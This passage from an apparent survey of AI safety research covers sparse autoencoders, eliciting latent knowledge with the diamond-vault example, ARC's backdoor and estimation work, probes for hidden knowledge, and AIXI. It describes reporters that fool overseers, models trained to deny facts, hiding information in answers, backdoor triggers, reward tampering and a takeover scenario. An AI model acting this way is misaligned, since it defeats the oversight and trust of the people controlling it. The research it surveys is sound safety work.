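These failures cast little doubt on superposition itself, since part of the evidence for it doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, earlier work on word meanings found that the vector for "tie" is a sum of more basic vectors, the most important of which lie close to words for clothing and for the results of competitions. The failures do undermine Elhage and colleagues' hope of ruling out deception with a complete list of features, because a list that changes with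 the random seed can't support a claim about everything the model might do.

### Overlap and the cost of small models

Another way to test the toy model is to derive a measurable prediction from it. Larger language models predict text better, and their loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that superposition is an important cause of this pattern.

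They changed the toy model so that the $i$-th most common feature appears at a rate proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. They also found that they could increase or decrease superposition by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks a network's weights. They gave it a negative value to make the feature vectors grow towards length 1.

With no superposition, a network with $d$ dimensions represents the $d$ most common features and leaves out the rest. Its loss is proportional to how often the omitted features appear, so the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. If they do, with exponent $\alpha>1$ and a very large number of features, the loss falls as $d^{-(\alpha-1)}$. At $\alpha=1.2$, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

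With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlap between them. The squared error that one feature causes in another grows with the square of their inner product. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared inner products of a unit vector with $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average $1/d$. The same average holds for a large set of directions spread evenly through the space. Doubling the width $d$ therefore halves the loss, and feature frequencies hardly matter.

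This breaks down if a few features are much more common than the others. The loss in the experiments fell as $d^{-a}$, with

$$a\approx\max\{1,\;2(\alpha-1)\},$$

so it departs from $1/d$ once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.5. Liu and colleagues observed this formula and can explain its two extremes, but they haven't derived it. In natural language, $\alpha$ is close to 1.

To test the prediction, they treated each token as a feature. The final matrix of a language model has one row for each token in its vocabulary. With more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, the rows have to overlap if the model is to represent them all. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/d$. They then fitted the loss with

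$$L=\frac{C}{d^{\,a}}+L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is the part that doesn't depend on the model's size, such as the unpredictability of language. The fit gave $a=0.91\pm0.04$. Published figures for Chinchilla, a well-known series of models used to study scaling, imply $0.88\pm0.06$.

The overlap measurement is weaker support than it looks, because random directions would give the same $1/d$ trend. It shows that the tokens are spread out, but not that training arranged them as it does in the toy model. The exponents are more informative. They are close to 1, although 1 lies outside both margins of error. But wider models also tend to have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of width and depth. They suppose that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also mention a rival theory, in which many parts of the network do the same task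 and their errors average out, that predicts the same inverse relation to width. Training models of different widths but equal depth would be a better test.

If the theory is right, developers have a reason to want more superposition. Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging it could let smaller models match larger ones. Elhage and colleagues had looked into removing superposition to make networks easier to understand, so adding more for efficiency would make models harder to interpret.

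### Overlap and adversarial attacks

Toy experiments by Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks easier to attack. If so, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. To do this, they needed a way to measure superposition without knowing the true features.

They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate $p_i$, the share of the total activation that goes to learned feature $i$. The effective number of features is

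$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

and superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons. Four features with equal shares give $F=4$, so on two neurons the measure is 2. If one feature takes 70% of the activation and the other three take 10% each, $F$ falls to about 2.6 and the measure to 1.3. In 100 toy models, the autoencoder-based measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the value calculated directly from the weights.

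The toy model predicts that superposition needs sparse features, and one result fits this well. Tasks such as sorting or reversing a short sequence use most of their features on every input. When Bereska and colleagues compressed networks for these tasks into fewer dimensions, the measure rose to about 1 but no higher, and compressing the networks further made them fail.

The prediction about attacks did not hold. Bereska and colleagues trained networks on deliberately altered images and counted effective features before and after. The number often grew, up to doubling, when the task had two classes, but tended to shrink, by up to 60%, when it had ten. Narrow networks lost features, while wide ones gained them. In ResNet-18, a deeper network, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. Robustness therefore improved alongside more superposition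 in some networks and less in others.

They interpret this as a matter of spare capacity. A network with room adds features that help it resist attacks, and a network without room has to cut back. Several results don't fit this account. In some cases, mild training against attacks increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it below the starting point. Some two-class networks also ended up with fewer features than three-class ones. Another limitation is that the measure counts features but doesn't capture how their directions are arranged. A network could gain features and still move the most easily exploited ones apart, so overlap may explain some attacks. But the simple claim that less superposition means more safety from attack is wrong for these networks.

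### Whether the tool makes models safer

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind had put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether it was worthwhile. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals such as catching a deceptive model, they should already do something useful that simpler methods couldn't.

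The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The test prompts came from different sources than the training prompts and included unfamiliar jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. The team expected a classifier using a few meaningful features to handle the new prompts better than a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the raw activations and might rely on accidental patterns in the training prompts.

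Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect on the new prompts, where it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. The best single feature couldn't even fit the training data. Classifiers using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the rebuilt activations $\hat h$ also did worse than one on the originals, so relevant information was lost in the autoencoder.

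The features did help Smith and colleagues notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, which a classifier could have used as a shortcut. They fixed the data before running the comparison, and this helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well. The two studies share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so they aren't fully independent.

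DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. It turned to comparing models and to studying models that researchers had trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. It kept sparse autoencoders as one of several tools, mainly for investigating unexplained behaviour.

Sam Marks, who had used sparse autoencoders to remove unwanted associations from a classifier, disputed what the test showed. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that cope better with new data. In his view, the experiment tested whether relying on a few concepts helps a classifier generalise, which isn't a claim about sparse autoencoders. He would blame some of these failures on interpretability as a whole. DeepMind's side replied that the probing result was only one factor in the decision, along with several other failed applications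 and known defects of the method. They added that a wide gap still counts against the autoencoders, because it means they didn't isolate a concept that people care about.

Marks's objection seems right, but it is only a defense of the idea that a perfect dictionary would be valuable. The evidence from random seeds and artificial data suggests that current dictionaries are far from perfect.

Marks sees more promise where developers know about a bad pattern but have no data that separates it from the good one. His example is a classifier that reads biographies and has learned to rely on gender. A person can look through the classifier's features and switch off those about gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so he accepted that the task was easier than he had thought. Another participant doubted that developers would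 often be unable to create the missing data.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed to describe a sparse autoencoder more modestly, as a way of sorting activations into groups that suggest hypotheses. One participant applied this description to cross-layer transcoders, a related method researchers use to graph how features in different layers affect each other. The participant praised that work for accepting that a person may have to correct the result by hand. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues still described a growing number of negative results on practical tasks.

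In these studies, researchers inside two AI companies used sparse autoencoders to study models and clean data. That falls short of the scale's top step, though practice may have changed since 2025. Smith and colleagues instead recommended linear probes for cheaply monitoring the most advanced models. Like the toy model, a linear probe assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, but it needs labelled examples of that concept and no theory of how the other directions overlap.

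## Eliciting latent knowledge

A linear probe needs examples that people have labelled correctly, but for some of the questions that matter most, people can't tell what the right answer is. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even in those cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation. Christiano, who also co-wrote the original debate proposal, had come to think that the most severe difficulties would remain even if debate worked.

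### The vault and the diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" illustrates the problem with a story about a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and many moving parts, which only an AI system can operate well. A trained network, called the predictor, takes the camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried them out. A search program runs many sequences through the predictor and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people.

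People can't follow the more complicated sequences, so they judge them only by the video. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or shows the camera a false picture, may look as good to them as one that stops the thief. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on an arms race between the owner's sensors and the owner's AI.

The predictor seems to have the missing information. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, its calculations must take the tampering into account somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be sure of the answer, and hope that it will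 also answer honestly in cases they can't understand.

### Two reporters with the same score

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, which consists of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. The two nets have different variables. The human's might include the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

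One possible reporter is the direct translator, which finds the diamond among the predictor's points and converts its position into the human's terms. Another is the human simulator. It uses only the predicted video and the actions, and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude.

Suppose the question is whether the diamond is still there. The first three cases below are training data, and the fourth comes up later.

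| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief holds a crooked photograph in front of the camera and takes the diamond | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| The vault's AI replaces the diamond with a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | None | No | Yes |

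Both reporters match every label, so nothing in the training data favours the honest one. If training produces the simulator, the search program will again choose plans that fool people.

Mistakes in the labels make this worse. If people mislabel 10 cases out of 1,000, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 990. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, because the two reporters are hard to separate even then.

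### Builder and breaker

They look for a solution by playing a game between a builder and a breaker, who may be the same person:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor works and how people answer questions.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead.
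5. The builder either shows that the breaker's story doesn't hold together or starts again with a new strategy.

The breaker's world has to be possible, but it needn't be likely. Christiano and colleagues insist on the worst case because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. Working on paper also lets them discard a strategy in less time than it would take to implement it. However, the breaker has to produce a blatant failure, which means that the question is about something concrete, the answer is plainly wrong, and the predictor is relying on the fact that the reporter denies.

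The builder could first try to collect better data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the cases truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and an observer who thinks of three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now gets the answer wrong in training. The breaker responds by proposing a reporter that imitates a much more careful observer, who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter answers correctly in training, but it still misses tampering that depends on physics no human understands.

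The builder can then give people AI assistants, trained by debate or a similar method, to help them understand more. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works perfectly. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, may find some facts with far less computation than assistants need to explain them. A future model might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the computation needed by one that could also explain why. The reporter could then simulate people who are as well informed as the available training computation allows, and it would miss any tampering that relied on facts those people never learned. On this argument, debate makes the human simulator more accurate but does not replace it.

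Since more data doesn't separate the two reporters, the remaining strategies depend on how a reporter computes its answers. Training can penalize some undesirable property of the reporter, so that when two reporters make equally few errors, it favors the one with the smaller penalty.

Penalising complexity is a natural approach, because the simulator has to contain a model of how people interpret what they see, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours. Suppose the model of people takes a million numbers to describe. That size depends only on people, so it stays the same however large the predictor becomes. If the predictor is small and its concepts resemble ours, the dictionary might take ten thousand numbers, and the penalty selects the translator. The breaker responds with a larger predictor whose concepts are less like ours. If it represents the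 world as atoms or fields, the rules for finding a person among them might take ten million numbers, and the same penalty now selects the simulator.

A subtler proposal penalises a reporter for reading results that the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief puts a false screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond, and leaves, and an hour later the screen tears. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will tear, because that determines what people will believe. The penalty should therefore favour the translator.

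This time the breaker imagines a more careful thief, who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the tampering is done, the predictor hasn't yet determined whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that people will think the diamond is safe. Suppose a reporter answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe so. That reporter finishes before the translator, so the penalty favors the wrong reporter.

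Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some clever set of training questions would make simulation much slower than translation, or that checking the consistency of answers across many cases would do the same. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the worst case has a solution, and a 25% chance that the next year would bring major progress.

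### Whether ELK is a formal object

Part of the problem can be stated precisely. Given a network, a loss function and a training method, a solution supplies a modified network that can also answer questions, takes about as long to train and run, and performs about as well at the original task. The modified network must also never give an answer when it unambiguously "knows" that another is better. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge and instead list signs of it, such as whether some part of the computation reliably tracks the fact in question and whether this improves the model's predictions.

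"Direct translation" also lacks a general definition. In the story, it is clear which of the predictor's variables correspond to the diamond, but nobody has defined which of the many possible mappings between two arbitrary Bayes nets is the correct one. The two nets may also divide up the world in incompatible ways. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch, and most of their report is about it.

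ELK therefore differs from debate, where a complexity theorist can take the definition of the judge and prove a theorem that anyone can check. A person can learn ELK's rules from one document, but must use judgement to decide whether a counterexample succeeds. Christiano and colleagues argue that this reliance on judgement does little harm as long as every known strategy fails in an obvious way. ELK also lacks a clear starting point for experimenters. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor found that ELK made sense as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

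A fully formal version now exists. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal influence diagrams, which show how the variables in an environment affect one another and which of them an agent can see when it makes a decision. An answer about a variable $Y$ is truthful if it equals $Y$. It is honest if it is the value that the agent itself considers most probable, given what it sees:

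$$\Pr_A(Y=y\mid \text{observations})\ \ge\ \Pr_A(Y=\hat y\mid\text{observations})\quad\text{for every }\hat y.$$

An agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally for its objective under any shift in the environment. Suppose an agent answers questions about the weather from a station's readings, and its reward depends on the real weather. If the wind gauge jams at zero and the agent learns of it, a robustly capable agent stops reporting calm and estimates the wind from the other instruments.

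The developers' feedback can depend only on what they observe. Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this limit. First, if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent ends up predicting the evaluator's verdict. Second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may still produce the one that predicts the verdict. The second proof formalises the table above by showing that the honest agent and the simulator give the same answers on every training distribution, so both earn the highest possible reward.

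This rules out only "indifferent" methods. A method that penalises some property of the network's internal computation isn't indifferent, and the 2021 report had already turned to such methods for this reason. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables. Their formal version of ELK therefore leaves out ontology mismatch, the part that Christiano and colleagues thought was hardest to define. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption it may be hard even to define an honest answer, since a question could be about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

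### The 2022 contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to play the builder in January and February 2022. Under the rules in its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could win $5,000 if it survived every counterexample already published. ARC would pay up to $50,000 for an idea that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

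The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Its earlier *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in prizes to eight people for proposals submitted before 14 January. The $274,000 almost certainly includes that sum, because it covers the whole contest and the later list of winners repeats several of the same names, though this isn't stated in either announcement.

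Nobody solved the worst case. The largest prize was $20,000, and the only one of that size in the first round went to Sam Marks, who proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose a thief takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. The translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way because they are nearly the same event. The simulator's answers change abruptly, because it reports a theft for each of the first nine attempts and a safe diamond for the tenth.

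A penalty for sudden changes needs a measure of how different two situations are, and the obvious one is the distance between the predictor's activations. The breaker therefore imagines a predictor that stores what it knows as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the translator's answers also change suddenly.

The most common prize-winning idea was to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI system, for example in guessing the predictor's activations. True answers should be more informative than guesses about what people believe. But a reporter can hide information in its choice of words or, if the rules prevent that, in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. People also can't check whether someone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter would have a reason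 to encode information in its answer to that question too.

The Alignment Research Center was pleased with the quality of the 197 entries but found that most explored approaches it had already considered. The problem had no agreed definition to prove things about, so a new participant could contribute a strategy or a counterexample. The entries produced some new ones but did not settle whether a solution exists.

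### From knowledge to explanation

ARC then looked for an approach that doesn't require knowing which of the predictor's variables stand for the diamond. In ordinary cases, the predictor predicts an image of a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera, while in the bad case it predicts the same image because of the tampering. If researchers had an explanation of the ordinary predictions, they could check whether it also accounts for a new one, and treat the case as suspicious if it doesn't. This would require a definition of "explanation" that works for computations too messy for proof.

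*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) makes a start on a problem that the Alignment Research Center described as open and central to its approach to ELK. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by treating two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and the problem is to formalize this kind of reasoning. One example is estimating how common pairs of primes that differ by two are, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the primality of $n$ and of $n+2$ were independent, about one $n$ in 191 would start such a pair. But $n$ and $n+2$ are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to one in 95. Allowing for divisibility by 3 reduces it to one in 127, and the corrections for all larger primes bring it to about one in 145. The final estimate fits the actual counts well, although nobody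 has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical general algorithm that takes a quantity $X$ and an argument $\pi$ and returns an estimate $G(X\mid\pi)$, which later arguments can revise. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties that a sensible estimator should have. They asked whether any algorithm has these properties and also resists misleading arguments, but knew of none. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, argued that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

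This programme makes sense only if surprising facts about computations have explanations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a similar belief the no-coincidence principle, and in 2025 ARC turned it into a conjecture in complexity theory. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits on $3n$ bits, which give every input a different output, and whether any input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. For $n=20$, $2^{40}$ inputs end in 20 zeros, and each has about one chance in $2^{20}$ of producing an output that does too, so a random circuit should have about a million such inputs. A circuit with none would be an enormous coincidence unless something about its structure prevents them.

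The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that a polynomial-time verifier can recognise such structure. For every circuit with no such inputs, some short advice should make the verifier accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice should work. The advice is like a witness in NP, but it need not be a proof, because the verifier may also accept a few circuits that lack the property. A theorist can work on this without having heard of the vault. Disproving the conjecture would be very hard, because a disproof would also show that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, the verifier could decide the property directly and the conjecture would be true.

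The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work on backdoors is also self-contained, and it did produce theorems. A backdoor is a change that makes a function misbehave on one special input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. It represents a model that behaves well except in some rare situation. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a formal version in which an attacker inserts a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger and a defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The defender can do this if the function belongs to a class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. It learns a fresh copy from the function's behaviour on random inputs, which almost never include the trigger, and then checks whether the copy and the original disagree on the input it receives. For general circuits of polynomial size, the attacker can hide the backdoor from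 any efficient defender, given standard cryptographic assumptions. Some classes, such as small decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn.

### Beating random sampling

In 2025 the goal became more concrete. *Competing with sampling* describes a reorientation around outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks output. The usual way to find a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an algorithm that exploits the network's structure should do at least as well. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a participant explains that the single heuristic estimator $G(X\mid\pi)$ has become a family $G_m(X\mid\pi)$, where $m$ is the amount of computation the estimator may use. ARC can now judge an estimator by its accuracy for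 a given amount of computation.

For example, suppose the input to a single ReLU neuron follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A formula directly gives the average output as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples would typically leave an error of about 0.006.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. It tracks averages, how pairs of neurons vary together and, when more precision is needed, how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

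For networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, the method provably achieves an average squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof requires a small $\varepsilon$ and polynomial activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, which samples usually miss. With the computation needed for $N$ samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%.

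The main restriction is that the weights were random. An untrained network has learned nothing, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit, and training can create the kinds of dependence that the method ignores. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. It describes the step to trained networks, which would require following the network through each adjustment of its weights, as likely to be much harder. The method also often takes longer than sampling on real hardware, because nobody has optimised it. On the four-step scale, this is a toy system.

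ARC has since opened a second contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates on the same kind of network (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). ARC judged the 2022 entries by its own opinion of their arguments, but anyone can check an estimate in the new contest by comparing it with the average of a very large number of samples. ARC made the question checkable by moving far from the vault example, though it still presents this work as its most promising approach to the agenda in the ELK report.

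Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He is confident that neural networks have explanations, but he gives under 50% odds that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

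### Drawing knowledge out of language models

Other researchers studied ELK experimentally. A language model's answers don't reliably show what it knows, because it learned to produce likely text. *Article Review* gives the example of an AI that writes, in Danish, that it doesn't speak Danish.

Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt proposed contrast-consistent search in *Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision* (2022). They wanted to find a direction for truth in a model's activations without telling the program which statements are true:

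1. Turn each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no.
2. Record the model's activations for both, and subtract the average for all "yes" statements from one and the average for all "no" statements from the other. This stops the probe from simply detecting the word "yes".
3. Train a linear probe that turns the activations into two probabilities, $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$, by minimising

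$$(p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}-1)^2+\min(p_{\text{yes}},p_{\text{no}})^2.$$

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting ½ for everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

However, the loss doesn't measure truth. For the fake diamond, a probe that tracks the truth gives "yes, it is there" a probability of 0 and "no" a probability of 1, while a probe that tracks what people would believe gives 1 and 0. Both have a loss of zero, so the method can't tell ELK's two reporters apart. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that a probe can also track an arbitrary property and have zero loss. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each text, the probes often detected which word had been added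 instead of the answer. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes failed to generalise in basic ways, for example to statements containing "not".

Later researchers stopped trying to find knowledge without labels and instead built models whose knowledge they could check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge from quirky language models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. They trained probes on cases where the model answered truthfully, then used them on cases where it didn't. The model separates true from false better in truthful contexts than in Bob's, and the best probe recovered 89% of that difference, or 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. This is good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while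 giving a wrong one, and that a probe trained on easy questions can find it.

The same model also had to give right answers when Bob was absent, so its training favored keeping the truth in an easily usable form. A predictor that never has to state the truth may not do this. *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, studies a problem closer to the diamond vault. A model learns to predict several measurements of whether something happened, and the task is to tell cases where it did happen from cases where someone faked every measurement. One of the four datasets is a version of the vault in program code. The paper's techniques beat simple methods on most of the datasets but left considerable room for improvement.

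In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but, when asked, said it didn't know the user's gender. A second AI system then tried to discover the hidden fact with various tools. The most effective tool overall was to write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue.

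In *Activation oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built something much closer to ARC's reporter. They trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. (These oracles are neural networks, unrelated to the oracles of complexity theory.) The oracle could recover facts that fine-tuning had added to a model, even though the facts weren't in the input text and the oracle had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. It matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals on four tests, and matched or beat every method compared on three of them.

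These experiments use real language models, the third step of the scale, but none addresses the worst case. The researchers planted the error or the secret themselves, so they could describe it in human terms and knew the right answer. An activation oracle is also trained on questions with known answers, where a direct translator and a human simulator would score the same. Success on a planted secret shows that a method works when the model's concepts are close to ours, but the breaker's predictor uses concepts that people don't have. No one has yet built a test model that uses such concepts, and in June 2026 Friedl and colleagues were still calling for better benchmarks and for test models with hidden knowledge.

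## AIXI and idealised agents

In the vault story, a predictor forecasts the result of each plan, and a search program picks the plan with the best forecast. AIXI is the ideal version of that design. Marcus Hutter defined it in 2000 as an agent that weighs every forecast a computer program could make and searches every possible plan. No computer can run it, but theorists can prove things about what it would do, including how it would treat the people who control its reward.

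### Every program is a hypothesis

At each step $t$, AIXI takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. The environment that turns actions into percepts is unknown, so AIXI treats every program that could produce percepts as a candidate. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs get more weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting in the 1960s as a precise form of Occam's razor.

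AIXI then picks the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $q$ is a program, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that respond to the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$ with exactly the percepts $e_1\ldots e_m$. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen drop out.
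- $r_t+\cdots+r_m$ is the total reward from now until the final step, $m$.
- Each sum over percepts averages over what the environment might do, and each maximum assumes that the agent will choose its best action at that point.
- The arg max at the front returns the action that begins the best plan.

Suppose there are only two candidate programs, and both describe a machine with two buttons. In both programs, the left button gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives no reward in the 3-bit program and a reward of 1 in the 5-bit program. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1.

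| Presses remaining | Expected reward from always pressing left | Expected reward from trying right first, then using the better button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

With ten presses, trying the right button first earns a total of 10 if the 5-bit program is correct. If the 3-bit program is correct, it earns nothing on the first press and a total of 4.5 over the other nine. The weighted average is $0.2\times10+0.8\times4.5=5.6$, so AIXI presses right. If it receives 1, the 3-bit program's prediction was wrong, so AIXI rules that program out and the weight of the 5-bit program rises from 0.2 to 1.

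Some versions of the theory also allow environments that behave randomly. The agent then multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the new percept. If two environments had weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and assigned the percept probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, their weights would become 0.08 and 0.16, or one third and two thirds after scaling to sum to 1.

AIXI explores here without being told to, because the information is worth more than the reward it gives up to get it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only on average. Other agents may get more reward in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity.

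### An agent that can reach its own reward

In the formula, the reward comes from outside and the agent can only earn it, but in a real system, equipment computes and delivers the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) points out that an agent could replace the program that computes its reward with one that always returns the maximum. The paper compares this to 1950s experiments in which researchers used electrodes to stimulate the pleasure centres of rats' brains.

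In 2011, Ring and Orseau studied a formal version by giving agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its percepts before they reach it. An agent that maximises reward uses the box to show itself the highest reward, and then has nothing left to do except keep itself running. An agent with a goal defined by its observations also uses the box, because it can show itself that it has reached the goal. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the one that sought knowledge did not use the box, because percepts it had written itself would teach it nothing.

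Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, asked whether an agent would reach the same point without a ready-made box. In their example, a screen shows a number that truthfully rates the state of the world, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent sees:

- The reward is the number on the screen.
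- The reward is the number that the camera sees.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. It receives a reward of 1, which fits only the second hypothesis. The designers wanted the agent to care about the state of the world, but the second hypothesis correctly describes the wiring, so no observation can refute it. An agent that plans far ahead would then want to protect the camera and the card from anyone who might interfere. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) had already described the extreme case, in which the agent takes over the world, neutralises the people who could stop it, and gives itself the maximum reward from then on.

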